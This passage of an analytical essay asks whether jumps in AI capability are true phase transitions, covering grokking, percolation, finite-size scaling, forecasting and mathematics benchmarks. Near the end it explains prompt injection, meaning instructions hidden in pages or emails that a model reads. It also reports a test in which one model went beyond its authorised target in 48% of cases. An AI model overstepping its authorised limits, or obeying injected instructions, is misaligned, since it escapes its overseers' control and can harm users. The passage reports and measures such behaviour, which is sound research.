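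The models also did not switch on all tasks together. Results on two sets of film reviews, with the usual labels swapped, had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and the correlation between results on sorting texts by sentiment and by topic was below 0.1.

Wen and colleagues suggest instead that general and superficial methods compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they trained a checkpoint further on text selected to favour one method or the other, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction. This competition could produce the swings even if the balance shifts gradually. If the tempting pattern affects every question about equally, a modest shift can flip nearly all the answers together, as on a benchmark whose questions are all equally hard. The gap between the probabilities would flip too,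 but plotting the logarithm of their ratio would show how far the balance had moved.

The swings can affect a finished model. After the same training on mathematics, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens did better on science questions than the one from 4.9 trillion. Part of a jump between releases could therefore depend on where each training run happened to stop.

### Differences that come from chance

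Most published graphs of emergence have one training run per model size, so they can't show how much results vary between runs of the same size. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, criticises research on grokking for the same reliance on single runs. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, scores from runs that differed only in their seed formed two peaks, and increasing model size mainly raised the chance that a run would score near the higher peak.

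Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch could come at any of four places, even though the chance of learning the task rises evenly from each size to the next.

The Pythia study suggests that larger models have better odds because they have more attention heads, and each head is another chance to find the right pattern. If every head independently had a 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and a model with 64 heads 96% of the time. In one of the study's two artificial tasks, many small heads did better than a few large ones with the same total width. In the other, heads also had to exceed a minimum size.

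Two peaks in the distribution of performance across runs are one sign of a first-order transition. They also appear when finding a pattern depends on luck, because at any moment some runs have found it and others haven't. Training the unsuccessful runs for longer can help separate these explanations. If those runs then succeed one by one, the two peaks reflect different waiting times rather than two stable states.

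### Thresholds set by the training data

The most successful prediction based on a real phase transition comes from Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small language model on an invented language with a fixed grammar and rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The main version had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps and the rules for subjects, verbs and objects at around 1,000. Later, it began to accept valid pairs of things and properties that it had never seen together. Its ability to put scrambled sentences in order improved shortly after each of the last two changes.

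To explain the last change, the team used percolation, the theory of how connections join up. Draw a dot for every thing and every property, and a line between each pair that appears together in the text. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. Beyond a critical number of lines, a large share of the dots belongs to one cluster. A model that can follow these connections can then infer new pairs. If lawyers and men share several properties, a lawyer can probably do other things that men do. With E things and K properties, the critical number of lines is about

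√(E × K)

or roughly 4,000 lines for the main version of the language. In an infinitely large network of dots, this is a true continuous transition, with a corner where the large cluster starts to grow.

The formula implies that quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of training steps before the model generalises. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this shift in both the share of valid sentences and the average probability of valid words. For unscrambling sentences, however, quadrupling the properties increased the steps about eightfold, and they don't explain why.

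This is better evidence than a steep curve, because the amount of data seen and the size of the problem are separate quantities and the theory predicts how one depends on the other. It is still incomplete, because the match is only in the position of the corner, and percolation also predicts that the corner sharpens as the number of dots grows. Nobody knows how to draw the corresponding dots and lines for ordinary text, let alone for the skills of a frontier model.

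A different kind of threshold may explain why small models miss rare skills however long they train. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford, Anthropic and other institutions, begins with a simple network that has room for only N features. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. The best network keeps the N most valuable features.

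For example, let a common task make up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and let the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If a feature's value is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first three features have values of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, and the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.08. A network with room for three features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, but one with room for four also learns the rare task's first feature. If the rare task's share rises to 12%, room for three is enough. The switch happens at 10%, where the rare task's first feature and the common task's third have equal value. The best solution then swaps one for the other without a jump in total loss, much as in the attention layer that Cui and colleagues analysed.

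A small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause weaker updates and the rare knowledge can accumulate.

Huang and colleagues then inserted two invented tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and they also did well on examples kept out of training. When the team grouped the same number of examples into larger, less frequent batches, the models learned less, as the forgetting explanation predicts. The experiment used only five model sizes, with gaps of up to fifteenfold between neighbouring sizes, so it can't show how sharply a skill appears as size increases. It does suggest that developers can lower the size at which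 a skill appears by adding examples, so a new ability in a larger model may owe as much to the choice of training data as to size.

### A claimed phase boundary across 63 models

The term "phase transition" often has a weaker meaning in AI research than in physics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming a discontinuity. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and states that its data can't distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth change. Amin (2026) goes further in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claiming that there is a critical model size and drawing an explicit parallel to superconductors.

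Amin collected scores for 63 base models (models without post-training) from 16 families. From one model size to the next, Amin divided the change in score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, by the change in score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Amin reports that this ratio is negative for small models and positive for large ones, and calls the point where it crosses zero the critical size.

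The estimate is best documented for the eight Pythia models, where the critical size is 3.5 billion parameters with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The interval extends past the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, so the data are only weak evidence that the family crossed the boundary. The correlation between the two scores is −0.989 across all eight models, including the two above the supposed boundary, so any reversal among the largest models can only be slight.

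A change of sign is also weak evidence of abruptness. A ball thrown into the air goes from rising to falling at a definite moment, but its velocity changes smoothly. Amin calls the change "not gradual", yet in the proposed formula the ratio is a linear function of the logarithm of model size, so it passes smoothly through zero. Such a line describes any score that falls gently, levels off and rises again. Amin acknowledges that others had already documented this U-shape for truthfulness.

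Other signs of a transition are missing too. The number of parameters is again both the control parameter and the size of the system, so no one can test whether the change sharpens as the system grows. The critical size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families have none. Dividing the scores by the width of the model makes the correlation positive in all five families that Amin tested this way. Amin takes this as evidence of a bottleneck at the model's output, but concedes that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself.

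Amin's claimed independent confirmation comes from two sizes of OLMo that both scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA, which makes the ratio zero. But Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary. The test has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and an exact zero is partly luck. The paper's best result is an equation fitted to Pythia that predicted the scores of three Llama-2 models with an average error of 5.6%. The equation may describe a useful regularity, but it is smooth, so its success across model families is not evidence of a sharp boundary.

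The claim about frontier models is weaker still. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and a science test, GPQA Diamond, mostly using scores reported by the developers. The scores had a correlation of +0.72, which would be expected if newer models were better at both tests. This doesn't extend the earlier result, which concerned different tests. All but one of the 34 models fall on the same side of the proposed boundary, which leaves only one model to compare them with. Five later releases fell within the predicted range, but that range extended 16 points in either direction. Another boundary depends on scores from four models.

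### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Smooth average loss doesn't rule out abrupt learning. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model, in which a network's ability consists of many separate skills, or quanta, that it either has or lacks. The network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and their frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th skill is useful in proportion to k^−(1+α). If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then after n skills

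remaining loss ∝ n^−α

apart from the part of the text that nobody could predict. This is the smooth curve of a scaling law, although every skill arrived in one step. The next skill removes only a fraction α/n of the remaining loss. With α = 0.5 and a thousand skills already learned, that is 0.05%, which no graph of total loss would show.

Several of the small experiments fit this account. When the Pythia study trained a model on another artificial task, the loss on each output fell abruptly at a different time, so the total loss fell in a series of small drops. The ranking of features by value in Huang and colleagues' network gives a reason for the order of learning. The reversals in OLMo3 fit less well, because the simple version of the model assumes a network keeps the skills it has learned.

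A small jump in one skill is visible when a test depends on that skill alone. It can also be visible when a task needs several skills at once, because the model succeeds only after learning the last one. A developer can cause a model to learn many skills at about the same time by adding a new kind of training data, and testers can make the jumps seem simultaneous by comparing only two distant checkpoints. All of this can happen without the skills affecting one another. In that case, the model has many abrupt changes but no collective transition, like a magnet whose spins flip independently.

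Tasks that share a prerequisite behave differently. In Lubana and colleagues' invented language, several tasks improved soon after the model learned a rule that they all needed. If something similar happened in a large model, many questions would switch from wrong to right within a narrow stretch of training. They would also switch together in runs with other seeds, though perhaps at a different time. Researchers could then transplant attention patterns from a checkpoint after the switch into one before it, as in the Pythia study, to see whether the same few heads account for the improvement on all the questions.

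## Testing whether the gain carries over to new and altered problems

Outsiders can't inspect the training runs of frontier models, but they can test whether a new model's gains extend beyond the problems its developer prepared it for. A phase transition in generalisation should change how a model handles many kinds of unfamiliar problems, so a higher score on a familiar benchmark isn't enough to show one. Testers can also use problems written after training ended, altered versions of known problems, subjects that training didn't target, and repeated or adversarial trials.

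A problem can be more or less unfamiliar to a model. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, by the blogger shash42, describes generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a model can extrapolate correctly from what it has seen. Developers can now create training data that resembles a benchmark using only a description of it, so a question can be new and still closely resemble the training data.

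### Problems written after training ended

Forecasting is a good test because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks bots and professional forecasters the same questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Each bot consists of one or more language models and software that gathers news and turns the models' answers into a forecast.

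*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots relative to a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
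| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The improvement between the middle of 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −28.6 to −11.4 in the earlier season and from −4.9 to 2.4 in the later one. Leaked answers can't explain the improvement either. But Wilson lists no score for the second half of 2025, so the bots could have caught up at a steady two points a month or all at once. The four earlier seasons are too noisy to show whether progress was steady or sudden. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout, even though reasoning models arrived during that period and sped up progress on other measures.

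Better software around the models may account for much of the catching up. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which all use the same prompt and differ mainly in the model. In spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points against the other in-house bots, and the bot using o3, which is seven months older, averaged 8.5. The intervals for those two scores overlap widely. In-house bots had come first and second in the two tournaments of early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten. The winner ran several kinds of news research in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus doesn't claim that this design caused the win, but a new model alone seems unlikely to explain a gain of almost 19 points.

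Other forecasting results look more gradual. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an in-house bot came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. It came 23rd of 539 that autumn with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a bot can climb 14 places without a new model. In spring 2026, a bot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130. On a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, the best language model trailed elite human forecasters in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). By summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

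The bots also kept improving after the team scores had become almost equal. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but in the summer only four did.

Mathematics offers problems that are new in a stronger sense. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that someone has solved but nobody has published. Expert referees grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro solved five of ten problems. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of a new set of ten, for a total of $36, down from $117 in June. If both models had a true success rate of 60%, the later one would lead by two or more about a quarter of the time. The October problems may also have been harder, since their human proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of 8. The result is therefore compatible with anything from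 no improvement to a large one.

An earlier round in February was less formal. OpenAI judged in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of an internal model's ten proofs were probably correct, though its staff had interacted with the model during the attempts. None of these results suggests that models went from solving no such problems to solving nearly all of them between two releases.

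An unpublished problem can still closely resemble published work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, found that systems did best on problems with such a resemblance. Three of the four systems solved one geometry problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had already published, and some copied its labels. No system made substantial progress on another geometry problem. But one system solved a probability problem with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees, so the successes weren't all imitation.

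The new problems showed a larger gap between models than ordinary benchmarks do. In October, every proof from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 had major errors, and reviewers rated the system below the best model of December 2025. By that measure it was at least ten months behind, whereas Epoch AI had estimated in May that open models lagged by about four months on general benchmarks.

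Competition problems are also new every year, but they resemble earlier ones more closely. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that the model earned nearly full marks on the latest US olympiad, a year after models had produced circular and incoherent proofs. Several generations of models came out in that year, so the two results show a large gain but do not establish a jump from one model to the next.

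### Open problems and the missing success rate

Open problems are a stronger test, because nobody has a solution that the model could have seen. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model on 372 such problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

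To tell whether this was a jump, we would need the success rate of earlier models on the same 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort behind a result, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but no success rate for a predecessor. Other published figures are no substitute. The mathematics commentator theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it published in August, a rate of 2%. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls those ten a selection, so there may have been more solutions. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another announcement before October. Rates of 2%, 45% and 9% within a few months probably reflect which problems OpenAI chose more than how its models changed.

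Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark supplies the denominator with a set of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed them all, and all were still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

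Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI's release lacked this controlled comparison, but the scores alone are weak evidence of a jump. A model with a 4% success rate would have about a one in sixteen chance of solving none of the 68. The scoring rule also gives no credit for partial progress or a proof in ordinary language, so the older models could have come close without scoring.

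### Altered versions of known problems

A tester can change the names, numbers or structure of a familiar problem while keeping the method that solves it. A new model that improves on the originals but not on the altered versions has probably memorised the originals, whereas memorised wording can't explain an equal improvement on both.

In 2024, researchers at Apple used a test called GSM-Symbolic to show that changing the numbers in school word problems lowered models' scores, and that adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much further. Those models are now several generations old. shash42 argues that today's models cope with completely new phrasing and misspellings, so small surface changes to a question have become too easy a test.

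The Firefox experiment described earlier is a more demanding example and compares two model generations. After Anthropic removed the two bugs behind nearly all of Mythos Preview's full successes, the model rarely succeeded fully, but it still gained at least partial control far more often than Opus 4.6 did. Its advantage therefore carried over to other bugs in the same browser, but mostly as an ability to gain partial control.

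The altered problems should include easier ones too. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards, and it couldn't have memorised the answers because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move from completion, and on a completed board it made several moves and then an illegal one. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

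Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no such starting board. The model had seen the last move of the puzzle a million times, but always at the end of a long solution. It had generalised almost perfectly as measured by error on unseen examples, the usual order parameter, but that error was low only for boards like those in training. A frontier model learns from far more varied data, but anyone who claims that its error on unseen problems fell abruptly should still test it on problems that the original test would almost never include.

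### Subjects that training did not target

If a gain appears only in subjects where the developer trained the model harder, the extra training is enough to explain it. To find out whether the model generalises differently, a tester has to use subjects that did not get extra training.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this aim, since it consists of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which lets the model select notes to carry forward. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the higher score came from a different harness, called a Provider Adapter. The same model thus gained 37 points without further training. Comparing the 99.9% with an older model's score under the standard harness would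 make the effect of the harness look like a leap in generalisation.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, taken across several kinds of work, give a broader view:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems solved | 0% | 3% |
| Tasks on a computer desktop (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Checks met in audit workpapers | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Audit workpapers that met every check | 44.2% | 43.6% |
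| Epoch Capabilities Index at Astra's release | 162 | 166 |

Astra solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it was hardly better than Sol at audit work. Both models failed more than half of the workpapers, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the small difference. On the desktop tasks, Astra improved by 7 points and cut the time per task from 75 minutes to about 40, which is a useful gain but an ordinary one in size. The 4-point rise on the index equals three to four months of progress at the recent pace.

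Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the same unevenness within Epoch AI's index. Astra scored a record 170 when Epoch AI used only mathematics benchmarks. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although it was ahead of that model overall. This pattern would appear if the companies trained their models for different things.

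The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, raises the same issue about the 372 mathematics problems. He thinks OpenAI disclosed too little to tell whether the model could be a step towards general intelligence or whether OpenAI could have exploited a field where computers can check proofs, with no wider effect. The First Proof results rule out the narrowest version of this worry, because Astra wrote those proofs in ordinary mathematical language for human referees, but they don't show whether the gain extends beyond mathematics.

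Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on a deliberately mixed set of jobs. It turned a small keyboard into a games console without public instructions, and designed a business that Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have found impressive from a team of MBA students. It also rebuilt a demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website, in which Mollick found no major errors. Its weaknesses were in taste and judgement. The first version of the course was accurate but dull, and the model didn't notice. These tests show impressive breadth, but Mollick didn't report giving the same jobs to the previous model, so we can't tell how much of it was new.

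Gains confined to trained subjects are evidence against a general transition. If a model switched from remembered cases to a general method of reasoning, it could use that method wherever it applied, so scores should rise at about the same time in subjects that had received no extra training. Instead, the fastest gains have mostly come where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found no break on WeirdML when reasoning models arrived, and METR found models still weak on tasks that call for judgement.

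This argument doesn't rule out a narrower transition. A model could change its method abruptly in mathematics alone, much as OLMo3's checkpoints switched methods on some tasks but not others. Broad gains wouldn't prove a general transition, because a larger pretraining run can gradually improve many abilities at the same time.

### Repeated and hostile trials

A single success may be luck, and repetition can rule that out. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the Erdős problems, often with larger budgets and a different set-up:

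| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Astra's overall rate of 3% in the original test therefore came from a mix of two problems it could solve reliably and many it may have had almost no chance of solving.

The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence of a real difference between the models than the totals of two and zero were. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126, and every success cost less than the $300 allowed in the original test. The four other models tried each problem once and failed all eight attempts. That contrast is very unlikely to be due to luck. But with only one attempt per problem, we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance or would have succeeded once in ten attempts, and a gradual trend would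 predict some intermediate success rates.

Hostile trials test whether a model keeps an ability when someone is trying to make it fail. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads during its work. Developers measure resistance by the share of attacks that succeed. To compare two generations of model, they need to use the same attacks, number of tries and safeguards, and some of the attacks should be new to both models. Otherwise, attacks may succeed less often on the newer model only because its developer trained it against them.

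OpenAI has published a related result from a test with no attacker. It built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This change is much larger than any in the table of abilities above, but it concerns whether the model respects limits, and the test does not measure resistance to prompt injection. A developer can train a model directly to respect limits once it knows about a failure, so this behaviour can improve sharply between two releases while the ability to solve problems improves at its usual pace.

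### When a model suddenly feels reliable

Users judge models on their own work, which no developer can have put in a training set, so their reports of sudden change are worth taking seriously. But a gradual improvement can feel sudden when it makes a tool worth using.

Suppose that a programming job takes an hour by hand. Briefing a model and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and a wrong result costs another 80, because the programmer has to undo it and then do the job by hand. If the model succeeds with probability q, the expected time in minutes is

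20 + 80 × (1 − q)

The expected time is 64 minutes at a success rate of 45%, so using the model wastes time, but it drops to 56 minutes at 55%, which saves time. Expected time falls linearly as the success rate q rises, but a sensible programmer switches from avoiding the model to using it for every such job when q passes 50%. The switch is even sharper for work that needs several successes in a row.

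Willison describes the first of his three inflection points in similar terms. Before Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's coding agent "didn't feel reliable enough" for daily use, because he had to correct it too often for it to be clearly faster than working alone. With the new model, the default result was usually right. OpenAI's coding agent, which used different models, became reliably useful to him in the same month. The two companies' models are more likely to have passed the same threshold of usefulness than to have gone through separate phase transitions within weeks of each other. The date also partly reflects when people had time to experiment, since Willison and many others tried the new tools over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January.

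The second inflection point, the arrival of models that can pursue a goal by brute force if they have the right tools, was harder for users to date. Willison had a first hint of it in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The public couldn't try a model of this kind until Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so part of what felt like a sudden advance was due to the delay in access.

His account of the third, in 3D modelling and game design, includes intermediate steps. In August, Claude Fable 5 made him a game that looked right but played very badly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did much better, though its game became dull after about 90 seconds. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 could make a boring strategy game entertaining after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing. The comparison isn't controlled, because the games and instructions differed, but it seems more like fast progress over a few months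 than a switch from one state to another. The 12 hours of testing may have mattered as much as the change of model.

These reports are good evidence that models became useful for new kinds of work, but we can infer little from them about how abruptly the models' abilities changed. Counting the corrections each model needed on the same jobs would be more informative than relying on a user's memory of when the corrections stopped being a nuisance.

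## Designing a test that separates a transition from a trend

Researchers can use the checks so far to trace a jump to the scoring rule, the benchmark or a change in training, and to see how broad a gain is. To find out whether a jump they can't explain this way is a phase transition, they have to check whether the change gets sharper in larger systems. They have begun to do this for grokking in small networks, and a laboratory could do the same with any language model small enough to train hundreds of times.

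### The experiment, step by step

Suppose that a laboratory wants to know whether language models switch abruptly from memorised cases to a general method of adding long numbers.

1. Choose an order parameter with a continuous score, such as the average log-probability of the correct answer on sums that the training text didn't contain. A direct measure of the method inside the model would be better still, if researchers know what to look for.
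2. Choose a control parameter, here the number of different worked sums in the training text per thousand model parameters. Keep the architecture, the tokenizer, the test conditions and the amount of ordinary text per parameter the same throughout.
3. Train models with, say, 10, 40, 160 and 640 million parameters at a dozen values of the control parameter. A coarse trial first shows roughly where the score rises, so that most of the values can lie close together there. Each value needs its own complete run, because a checkpoint from halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to a finished model that saw half as many sums.
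4. Repeat every combination with about 30 seeds.
5. Save checkpoints often, and train until the score stops changing. Otherwise an apparent threshold may only mark the point at which the models ran out of training time.
6. Before training the largest models, publish the scoring rule, the predicted results and the results that would count against a transition.

This design takes 1,440 training runs. A model four times as large is also trained on four times as much text, so it takes 16 times as much compute, and the largest models account for about 94% of the total. At 20 tokens per parameter and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the total is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Any frontier developer could run it, since that is roughly 1/5,000 of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

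The experiment also needs control runs in which the ability cannot develop, to check for false alarms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast when induction heads would form in individual runs of small models. The warning sign was the earlier formation of attention heads that attend to the previous token. At first the sign worked perfectly, and it never appeared in control models trained on text without repetition. Howe then built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the sign gave a false alarm in all ten control runs. A stricter rule, which also required some early improvement in copying, gave no false alarms in either language. For addition, the controls could be models trained on the same sums with the answers shuffled.

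### Finite-size scaling with invented numbers

Define the width of the change as the range of the control parameter over which the average score goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise. In a phase transition, the width shrinks as a power of the system size N:

width ∝ N^(−a), with a greater than zero

In a crossover, the width settles at a fixed value. The numbers below are invented to show the difference. In both cases, the score is halfway through its rise at 20 sums per thousand parameters, and the curve is symmetrical.

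| Parameters | Width in a phase transition | Width in a crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 40 million | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 160 million | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| 640 million | 1.00 | 4.06 |

With only the two smallest models, a researcher would see the width fall from 8 to 4 for the transition or from 8 to 5 for the crossover, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Larger models separate the two cases. The exponent a between neighbouring sizes is the logarithm of the ratio of their widths divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. It stays at 0.5 for the transition but falls from 0.34 to 0.12 and then 0.03 for the crossover.

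Rescaling the curves also shows this. The rescaling multiplies each model's distance from the midpoint by √(N / 10 million), which is 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the four models. In the transition, the models reach 90% of their rise at 24, 22, 21 and 20.5 sums per thousand parameters, which is 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 above the midpoint. The rescaled distance is 4 in every case, so the rescaled curves coincide. In the crossover, the rescaled distances are 4, 5, 8.5 and about 16, so the curves spread apart.

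The exponent a can also be a clue to the kind of transition. In a first-order transition, such as the magnet's in a changing field, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so a = 1.

Curves that coincide are weaker evidence than they look, because the researcher can adjust the midpoint and the exponent until they match. Small exponents are especially hard to trust. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) applies finite-size scaling to a continuous score, the loss, with the number of training examples as the system size. One of its fits implies an exponent of about 1/8, so the training set would have to grow about 270-fold to halve the width. Over a smaller range, such slow narrowing would be difficult to tell from a crossover. It is safer to fit both formulas to the three smaller models and use each to predict the width for the fourth. In the invented example, the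 two predictions differ by a factor of four.

### What the method has found for grokking

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied most of this design to addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how strongly the network's internal activity on unseen sums is concentrated in a few patterns. For each of 13 primes between 53 and 251, they trained networks from 50 seeds at each of ten training shares, for a total of 6,500 runs. They then added 3,300 runs on a finer grid with primes up to 397.

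The rise became steeper as p grew. To locate the threshold, the team used a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets stand for averages over seeds. U depends on the shape of the distribution of results but not on its scale. At the critical point of a continuous transition it has nearly the same value for every system size, so the curves for different sizes cross there. If they have no common crossing, the change may be a crossover, as *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains. Bi and colleagues found crossings clustered around a training share of 39% on the first grid and 42% on the finer one.

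They also compared two formulas for the peak scatter between seeds. In one, the scatter grows as a power of p, and in the other it levels off, as it would in a crossover. The power law fitted better by 11.4 points on the first grid and 16.8 on the second, using a criterion similar to the BIC. Statisticians usually regard a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence for the better-fitting formula.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of crossover, but several doubts remain. The largest prime was less than eight times the smallest, and the team tried only one formula that levels off. The order parameter has no upper limit and reached higher values at larger p, which could account for some of the extra scatter. No run lasted more than 40,000 steps, so the threshold may partly depend on when training stopped.

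Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed because they think that changing the number of parameters changes the kind of system as well as its size. This is a fair objection to using model size as the system size in the addition experiment. The laboratory could address it by repeating the experiment with one model and using the number of digits as the system size, although the model might not be able to handle very long sums. A transition that appeared under both definitions of system size would be much more convincing.

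Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, used training time as the control parameter instead. For seven values of p, they recorded when each run first got half of the unseen sums right. The spread of these times, relative to their average, shrank roughly as p^(−0.71). A separate calculation, based on the strength of the connections between the network's units, gave p^(−0.69), and the rescaled curves coincided.

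A shrinking spread alone would be weak evidence, despite the impressively close agreement, because averaging over a larger problem also makes runs more alike. The scatter in the team's order parameter, the total size of the weights, also peaked at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), well before accuracy rose fastest, at epoch 145.

### Two-peaked results, hysteresis and scatter

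If the scores of runs that differ only in their seed form two peaks, that suggests a first-order transition, and the gap between the peaks should become emptier as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues checked for two peaks with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. For their language models' losses on exam questions, the probability of such a departure by chance was below 0.001. But two peaks can also appear because only some runs happened to find a pattern, so the tester needs to keep training the runs that didn't.

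The tester should plot every run, not just the typical one. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, successful runs appeared suddenly once a model had three layers, but the most common result jumped only in larger models. A graph of typical scores would therefore have overstated the model size the task requires.

A single peak doesn't rule out a continuous transition. Bi and colleagues found one peak at every setting in their grokking experiment, but the Binder cumulant became strongly negative at the largest primes, which is more typical of a first-order transition. They leave the kind of transition undecided.

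Hysteresis is a sign of a first-order transition only. To look for it, the laboratory could raise the share of sums in the training text from 1% to 3% in small steps, then lower it again. If the model adds better at 2% on the way down than on the way up, its state depends on its history. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) describes a similar test on a trained model, in which the researchers apply an artificial push towards one of two states.

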